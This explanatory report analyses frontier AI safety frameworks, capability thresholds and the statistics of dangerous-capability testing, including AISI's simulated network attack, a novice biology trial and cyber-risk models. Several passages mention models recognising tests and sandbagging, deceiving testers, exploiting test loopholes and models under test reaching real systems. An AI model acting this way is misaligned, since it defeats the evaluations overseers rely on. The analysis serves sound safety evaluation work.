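Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that it described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident. So the company can still slow down without a trigger, but others can't predict when it will.

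### How specific the frameworks are

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve include the three companies above, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Anterola and colleagues report that, by METR's count, nine policies have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development. All twelve have some way of holding the company accountable. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the counts for halting may now be too high.

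These counts show which elements a policy contains but not how precise they are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the same kind of policy in more detail, scoring twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers published each of the 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasons.

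The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the gap is therefore due to demands that at least one developer has already met.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI does quantify severity, defining severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm without saying what probability would be low enough. Two assessors could both follow the framework even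 if one accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and the other insisted on 1 in a million.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a short policy. They checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The criteria follow a 2025 proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, and someone with a different idea of good risk management would have chosen others. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34 per cent may no longer apply.

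The finding on risk tolerance is more solid than the overall ranking because it depends less on how the researchers weighted their criteria. Anyone can check whether a framework states a maximum probability of harm. DeepMind also concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, published in the newsletter frontierrisk, describes the April update as an improvement but still finds too little outside accountability.

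Companies sometimes have a reason to word thresholds vaguely. A company that writes a precise threshold for an ability no model yet has may choose the wrong test, and then have to follow it or publicly abandon it. This risk is a good reason to revise thresholds often, but a weaker excuse for leaving out the acceptable probability of harm, which is a choice about values and doesn't have to wait for better tests.

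### A threshold with a number

OpenAI recently proposed more measurable thresholds. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity and other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. To calculate it, a tester multiplies together the probabilities the model gave to each token that actually came next, then raises the product to the power of −1/N, where N is the number of tokens. If a model gave four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

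Two assessors with the same model, text and code would get the same number, which is a big improvement on "reasonably hardened". But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two developers' models each give the same passage a total probability of 2^−400. The perplexity is 16 for the model that divides the passage into 100 tokens and about 9.2 for the one that divides it into 125, although both predict the passage equally well.

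Pachocki also accepts that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at planning a cyberattack while its perplexity stayed the same. For the first limit, OpenAI proposes that the safeguard criteria focus on whether people can still monitor the models, so assessors would again have to decide how much monitoring is enough. OpenAI has published perplexity figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

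## Deciding from test results whether a threshold has been crossed

Few developers define a capability threshold as a test score, so most have to judge from several kinds of test whether a model has crossed it. Passing one of these tests means the model has shown a dangerous ability.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a single test is unlikely to show whether a model has crossed a biological threshold, and it is still unclear which combination of tests would. Adding tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent tests each miss a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time, all three will miss it only once in 1,000 cases. But if they all miss it because the testers are bad at prompting models, the combined miss rate stays close to 10 per cent.

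### Four kinds of test

Benchmarks are the easiest tests to run, because they are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mostly mark by itself. A developer can finish them within days. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that developers often use them to compare a new model with an older one. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions than a model already judged safe without safeguards, it is probably safe too. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a benchmark leaves out most of what an attacker has to do, such as obtaining materials and working in a laboratory.

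Expert red-teaming costs more. Specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. If they succeed, they have a concrete example that other experts can check. But specialists know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a novice might get much less out of the same model. If they fail, they have shown only that they couldn't find the ability in the time they had. If five testers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a particular dangerous answer, all five will miss it about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5).

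In a simulated task, the model has to do something closer to the real thing, such as breaking into a practice network. A pass shows that it can combine several abilities, at least under the conditions of the test. A fail can be hard to interpret, because the model may have failed for a reason that has little to do with the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had this problem in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to cross first. The test therefore gave very little evidence about whether the model could attack industrial equipment.

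The most expensive tests are controlled trials, in which researchers give a randomly chosen group of participants access to a model and compare their results with those of the other participants. Only these trials directly measure uplift, the extra success that people get from using the model. If the group with access does clearly better, that is strong evidence that the model helps similar people with similar tasks. If there is no clear difference, the model may not help, or the trial may have been too small to show that it does. The Frontier Model Forum thinks trials may be best used occasionally, to measure the general level of risk, because running one for every model may not be feasible.

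### Ruling a danger out

A rule-out test is one that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass. It is usually easier than the dangerous task itself. For example, a model that can't correct errors in laboratory protocols probably can't guide a novice through months of laboratory work, though a model that passes this test might still be harmless.

Suppose testers initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would fail their test 5 per cent of the time, and a harmless one would fail it 60 per cent of the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is dangerous at

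(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 3.4 per cent.

A fail almost rules out that the model has crossed the threshold. If the model passes, the chance that it has crossed rises to about 50 per cent, which leaves the testers undecided. They can then run a harder and more expensive test, or add safeguards without one.

This reasoning depends heavily on dangerous models failing only 5 per cent of the time. If clumsy prompting made them fail 40 per cent of the time, a fail would leave a 22 per cent chance that the model was dangerous, not much lower than the testers' initial estimate of 30 per cent.

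Testers can also choose the wrong ability to test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can't come up with ideas for new biological threats but could help an attacker in ways nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, one good at ideas and one good at details, even if each fails a test by itself. Something similar happened by accident in a study from the research organisation RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). One model saved time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had begun.

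### The 32-step network attack

AISI's best-known simulated task, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps.

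AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Anterola and colleagues list 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, citing OpenAI's report on the model. Chance could easily produce a difference of one success in ten attempts.

The rule of three used for the fraud screen's pilot is too rough for only ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 26 per cent. An assessor who sees no successes in ten attempts can therefore rule out only success rates above about 26 per cent. Ruling out rates above 5 per cent takes 59 failures in a row, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05, and ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes 299.

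AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, so 59 attempts could use 5.9 billion, which is a lot of computation for one test of one model. If even one attempt succeeded, the assessor would need many more attempts to rule out a 5 per cent success rate.

The table gives each model's results at the full budget of 100 million tokens, with the true success rates consistent with them. It shows these rates as a two-sided 95 per cent interval, or as a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit for models with no successes.

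| Model | Full completions | True rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 5 | up to 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Anterola and colleagues put the success rates of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 below 5 per cent. That may be true, but there were too few attempts to establish it. They also count 15 attempts for Opus 4.5, although AISI ran only five of them to the full budget.

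Even the improvement from 3 to 6 completions could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37 per cent of such comparisons. The newer version also completed the industrial attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it is stronger because no model had completed that attack before.

### A trigger that needs one success

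Anterola and colleagues want all developers to use the same trigger for cyberattacks. At the lowest of their proposed levels, a model needs stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. They test this with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to calculate which success rates are consistent with a given number of successes. The trigger applies if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

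The rule is meant to keep the decision from "turning on a single noisy draw", but it is equivalent to requiring at least one success. The lower end of the interval is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. For one success in n attempts, this is 1 − 0.975^(1/n), or about 0.25 per cent with 10 attempts and 0.0025 per cent with 1,000. It never reaches zero, because a model with a success rate of exactly zero can't succeed even once.

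This isn't necessarily a bad rule. A model that completes 32 steps once has shown that it can, unless it found a loophole in the test or the testers marked it wrongly. Checking the record of a successful attempt is therefore more useful than calculating the interval.

The larger problem is that two assessors could get different answers. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If two laboratories each tested it ten times, they would disagree about 48 per cent of the time on whether it had met the trigger. With 59 attempts, the same model would meet the trigger about 95 per cent of the time, so a developer could reduce the chance of meeting it by running fewer attempts. Anterola and colleagues rightly want the number of attempts fixed in advance, which does more for consistency than the interval does.

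A rule that was very cautious about noise would require the lower end of the confidence interval to be above, say, 5 per cent, which takes three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would then meet the trigger on AISI's result but not on OpenAI's. The stricter rule would also miss dangerous models more often. A model that could take over the network one time in five would succeed at least once in about 89 per cent of tests, but three or more times in only about 32 per cent.

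### How the token budget changes the result

Models can use extra tokens to try another approach, check their work or recover from mistakes, so a model that fails a test with a small budget may only have run out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of larger budgets on seven benchmarks with up to 12 models. They let models use far more tokens than usual, submit answers repeatedly, and replace the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary.

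The effect of a larger token budget varied greatly between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, although that figure comes from only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

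On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. These results qualify what AISI wrote in April, when the earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the token limit, and Anterola and colleagues' statement that performance on this test shows no plateau. For most of these models, though, a result of "0 of 10" at 100 million tokens might not hold at a billion.

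Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the budget at 100 million tokens so that results are comparable. But an attacker could use more, and a fixed budget becomes less cautious if tokens get cheaper. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score at every budget over a wide range, which shows what attackers could do with a little money or a lot. A developer could use a fixed budget to compare models and a much larger one to look for danger, though it would still have to decide how much money to assume the attacker has.

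### Alert levels and retesting

A developer that waits until a model crosses a threshold may have no time left to build safeguards. To avoid this, developers can set an alert level, a lower score at which they begin to prepare or run more thorough tests. The gap between the alert level and the threshold is the safety margin that the EU Code of Practice requires.

Part of the margin allows for measurement error. If a model answers 45 out of 100 questions correctly, its true ability on questions of that kind could be anywhere from about 35 to 55 per cent. If it scored 45 per cent on 1,000 questions, the range would be about 42 to 48 per cent. A developer whose threshold is 50 per cent could conclude from the 1,000-question test that the model is below the threshold, but not from the 100-question test.

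The rest of the margin allows for improvement. The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, illustrates how quickly a model can go from never succeeding to succeeding often. If each step had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, a model would complete the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time, and ten attempts would usually produce no completions. At 98 per cent per step, it would complete the attack about 52 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't equally hard or independent, but completion rates on long tasks tend to rise sharply like this, so counting completions gives very little warning.

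The average number of steps completed gives more warning. If a developer had set its alert level at 16 steps, half of the attack, Opus 4.6 would have reached it in February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview first completed the attack. An alert level of 20 steps would have given no warning, because the average rose from 16 to 22 with the next model. A developer choosing a level in advance would not have known this. Two months is not long for building and testing safeguards, so a cautious developer might have preferred an alert level of 11 steps, which Opus 4.5 averaged in November 2025.

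Results also go out of date after release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests treating a result as valid only for a limited time. If a developer has a margin of 10 percentage points and expects better techniques to add 2 points a month, the margin will last five months. If testing and new safeguards take six weeks, the developer should start retesting after three and a half months. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found that nine of the twelve safety policies it compared set requirements for how often to evaluate models. A fixed interval is easy to check, but techniques improve irregularly, so a developer should also retest when somebody releases a much better tool.

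A test result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Developers keep training a model while outsiders test it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces some of the confusion about Mythos Preview to this. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations was much stronger. Anyone who relied on tests of the early version would have underestimated the version in use. Some developers are trying to test a version from late in training and then use automated checks to confirm that later changes are small. The Forum considers these methods unreliable so far.

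### A laboratory trial with novices

The trial most relevant to biological thresholds took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

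Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

Because there were only nine successes, the apparent lack of benefit from the models is weak evidence either way. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

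Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both 1, meaning no effect, and 2, so the trial doesn't establish that AI helps or rule out the possibility that it doubles a novice's chances. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates were clear, so it deserves less weight than the one they registered in advance.

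The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. By a standard approximation, the trial would have needed roughly 630 people, about four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect.

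Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences.

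A developer whose threshold was a tenfold increase in success could take some comfort from the trial's upper limit of 2.62, but one whose threshold was a doubling couldn't. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped to fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, acknowledges that developers have to use their own judgement about how much uplift is significant.

The result also applies only to models from mid-2025, and a similar result in cybersecurity became outdated within a year. In an earlier RAND trial, participants attempted hacking challenges with help from chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. In April 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs itself. It solved each one in under an hour with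 very little guidance, for a total of less than $20.

The two RAND results aren't directly comparable, because the agent did the work itself, while the chatbots only advised people. Biology may change more slowly for the same reason, since an agent can type commands but can't yet pipette for a novice. Still, it would be unwise to use the Cambridge trial as evidence about a model released in late 2026.

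### Why a test can underestimate a model

The most common reason tests understate a model's abilities is weak capability elicitation, which means that the testers don't bring out the best the model can do. For example, the model may refuse a task that an attacker could find a way to make it do. Developers therefore often test a version that rarely refuses, sometimes with extra training on the dangerous subject. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what a realistic attacker could manage. This is sensible but hard to do consistently, because one assessor may imagine a student with a free account and another a well-funded group with its own programmers.

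Small details of a test can matter as much as effort. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The extra attempts raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when they weren't. Whether a test should include this feedback depends on the threat. A hacker finds out at once whether a password works, while someone following a laboratory protocol may not learn of a mistake for days.

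A test can also become saturated, meaning that nearly every new model gets nearly every question right. It then cannot distinguish a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one. Anterola and colleagues rejected the hacking benchmark Cybench because the best models already score about 93 per cent. AISI has a similar problem with its own set of shorter hacking tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even though AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can still compare new models with old ones, and it says that the results understate what the models can do. A developer that used those results to rule out a danger would be misusing them.

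The third reason is harder to correct. A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that more models now recognise tests. Adding questions or attempts wouldn't help, because the model could hold back in all of them. The Forum suggests treating an unexpectedly low score as a warning sign, since it may come from sandbagging or from a fault in the test. This works only if the developer has a good idea of what score to expect. A model that held back slightly and scored about as well as its predecessor would be much harder to catch.

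### Why a test can overestimate a model

Most simulated attacks are easier than real ones. In The Last Ones, no security staff respond to the attack, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access. AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

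Even modest defences could make a large difference. If defenders had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping each of the 32 steps, an attacker would get through all of them about 19 per cent of the time. A model that completes the undefended attack in 60 per cent of attempts would then succeed in about 12 per cent. In practice, the chance of detection would vary a lot between steps, and a model that knew about the defenders might take more care to avoid detection. Sperisen and colleagues, like AISI, want future tests to include active defenders, but they point out that such tests cost much more and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

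The biology trial was also easier than real life in some ways. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. These advantages probably made both groups' success rates higher than they would be in real life, but they don't necessarily bias the comparison, because both groups had them.

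Loopholes can also raise a score. If a model finds the answer in a file that the testers forgot to delete, it hasn't shown the ability they wanted to measure, although finding the file may be worrying for other reasons. A generous scoring rule can raise a score too, by counting answers that nobody could have used. McFadyen and colleagues gave models credit if any of their submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, because models sometimes found the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

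A test with a small token budget and no defenders underestimates the model because of the budget and overestimates it because of the missing defenders, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Overestimating is the safer error when the test is meant to rule out a capability, because a model that can't take over an undefended network almost certainly can't take over a defended one. If the model passes, the result is much weaker evidence about real attacks, and the developer needs to run a harder test or model the remaining steps to harm.

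### When to test

Many triggers depend on tests that a developer finishes shortly before release. This works reasonably well for misuse by people with few resources, because they can't get access to a model before its release. It works less well for dangers that can arise earlier. The Frontier Model Forum lists three: a model might act by itself in unexpected ways, it might deceive its testers, or a sophisticated adversary might steal it during training.

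In 2026, models under test reached real systems outside the laboratory, a risk that had until then been hypothetical. A trigger tied to public release would have come too late, since the models hadn't been released. The tests themselves were part of the danger, because a laboratory that wants to find out whether a model can break into networks has to give it tools and a target. The laboratory must therefore contain the model as if it already knew the model could break in.

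Some policies require earlier testing. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its own staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its capability levels for automated AI research. The EU Code requires risks to be acceptable during development too, so a provider can't leave all its testing until the end.

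A model tested partway through training often can't follow instructions well enough to show what it knows, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks a capability. Developers can instead track simple measures, such as perplexity and a few benchmarks, during training and test more thoroughly if one of them changes sharply. The Forum admits that nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from such measures.

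The best tests are also the slowest. Benchmarks take days, and more targeted tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks. The biology trial ran for eight weeks, and its results came out six months after it ended, by which time developers had replaced the models. A company that releases a new model every two or three months can't wait for a trial of each one, so it has to decide before it has the best evidence. It can add safeguards first and test afterwards, as the Forum says some developers may do, or give the model to a small group of trusted users while testing continues.

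## Modelling the steps from capability to harm

Suppose a laboratory's tests show that its model can take over a weakly defended practice network in six attempts out of ten. The laboratory still doesn't know how many criminals will use the model this way, how many real companies are as poorly defended, or how much a break-in will cost them. A model with this score may do almost no harm if only 50 vetted customers have access, but may cause billions of dollars in losses if anyone can download it.

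Estimating risk from a capability score requires modelling the steps between them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies setting capability thresholds mostly considered whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and gave much less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

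### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first choose such a limit, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk above it without safeguards. Those capabilities would become the company's capability thresholds, and it would rely mainly on them when deciding whether to release a model.

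Risk estimates would inform both decisions but not determine either, because they are still too unreliable. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or arrange more thorough tests. This is a sensible way to use weak estimates, since a test score is much easier to check than a forecast of harm. But this approach lets the company decide when an estimate is too unreliable to act on, and a company eager to release a model can easily find reasons to doubt a high estimate.

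*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on the result. The evaluators therefore need to know which harms to count and over what period. American regulators used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch, such as explosive debris, to 30 in a million. They now limit the combined risk from all three to 100 in a million, which is about as strict. An assessor who compared the risk from ransomware alone with a limit meant for all cybercrime would be too lenient. A limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a weapons project that took three years.

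### The expected-harm model

The expected harm from one kind of attack is the number of attempts per year (N) times the probability of success (P) times the average harm from a success (h). The modeller calculates this for every pathway, meaning one kind of attacker using one kind of attack, adds up the results, and subtracts the same sum for a world without AI:

added harm = Σ (N × P × h, with AI) − Σ (N × P × h, without AI)

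Here is an invented example with two pathways.

| Pathway | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100,000 × 1% × $10,000 = $10 million | 150,000 × 2% × $10,000 = $30 million |
| Ransomware | 200 × 5% × $4 million = $40 million | 250 × 8% × $4 million = $80 million |
| Total | $50 million | $110 million |

AI adds $60 million a year. Capability tests mainly provide evidence about P, but in this example AI also increases N. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. Without the agent, the criminal might not have attempted any of these attacks.

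Like any expected value, the total doesn't show whether the harm comes from thousands of small frauds or from a small chance of one disaster.

### Multiplying the stages of an attack

Most attacks succeed only if the attacker gets through several stages. If there are five stages and each has a 0.5 chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 0.5^5, or about 3.1 per cent, of the time. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 0.6, the attack succeeds 0.6^5, or about 7.8 per cent, of the time. Raising the chance of success at each stage by a fifth therefore makes the whole attack about 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

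If AI raised the probability of success at only one stage to 0.6, the overall probability would rise by a fifth, to 3.75 per cent. Making one stage certain to succeed would only double the original overall probability. A laboratory that tests a single stage can therefore overestimate the danger if the model doesn't help with the other stages, or underestimate it if the model helps a little with every stage.

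Attackers can complete some stages by more than one route. If an attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the chance of completing the stage is 0.75 (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). A modeller who included only one route would underestimate the risk.

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the attacker having passed all the earlier stages. Suppose half of attackers are skilled and succeed at each stage 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate at each stage is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages would again give 3.1 per cent. But about 30 per cent of attacks would succeed, nearly all of them by skilled attackers. Most attackers who pass the first stage are skilled, so the probability for the second stage should be 82 per cent.

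### From benchmark scores to damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this approach into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, and keep the most important ones.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
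3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that stand in for quantities in the model.
5. Have experts estimate how each quantity changes as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times.

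The result is a range of possible yearly damage, which a company could use to estimate, for example, the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025; also cited under the name of co-author Steve Barrett) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It measures harm in dollars and takes the attack stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

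The study uses two benchmarks as key risk indicators. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, the experts estimated how likely an attacker would be to get through a given stage using an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. An expert might, for example, put the chance at 30 per cent without AI, 40 per cent if the model could solve the second task, and 55 per cent if it could solve the fourth. Anyone can then look up a new model's score and find the matching probability without asking the experts again.

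This mapping assumes that a model that solves a hard task also solves all the easier ones. It also uses hacking tasks for stages that need quite different skills, such as deceiving an employee, because the researchers had no suitable benchmark for those stages.

### Which estimates came from people

The baseline figures come from sources such as police reports, security companies and case studies, and a human expert reviewed each scenario. Murray and colleagues tested this kind of review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer.

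Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates per round, so the researchers didn't repeat the exercise for the other eight scenarios. For those, they prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

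The researchers could compare the AI model's estimates with human ones only in the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, so the human estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth, but a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on the totals for the other eight scenarios.

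The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. That may be because all five were the same AI model.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimates implied that the best AI available in October 2025 increased total risk. The increase was larger for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, notes that the causes of the increase also varied. In some scenarios AI enabled attackers to do new things, while in others it made attacks faster or let less skilled people carry them out.

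The finding of increases in seven of nine scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage. Cybench, one of their two indicators, has since become saturated.

### A billion-dollar limit on cyber harm

Anterola and colleagues use the expected-harm model to ask who could safely have access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from their baseline of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage without AI (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They divide this among ten pathways and estimate how much harm AI would add to each if the model were public. Their estimates add up to $67.9 billion a year in additional harm.

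They then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 for open weights, which let anyone download the model, modify it and remove its safeguards. The table shows a range where the factor differs between types of attacker.

| Who has access | Factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
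| The public, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. This target depends on the baseline cost of cybercrime, and would be about 7 per cent if that cost is $100 billion a year and about 0.7 per cent if it is $1 trillion.

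Most of the other inputs are the researchers' guesses, as they acknowledge. They chose the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss for each pathway so that the ten pathways would add up to $500 billion. They also guessed how many attempts AI would add, and set the release factors without citing a source. Nobody has measured, for example, how often criminals get through user vetting. The low figure for vetted users therefore shows what vetting would have to achieve, but is not evidence that any developer's vetting achieves it.

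The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, where it applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total over all incidents, most of them small. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the limit only as a rough point of reference. The mismatch makes a large difference, though, because a 0.2 per cent rise in yearly cybercrime damage would amount to $1 billion.

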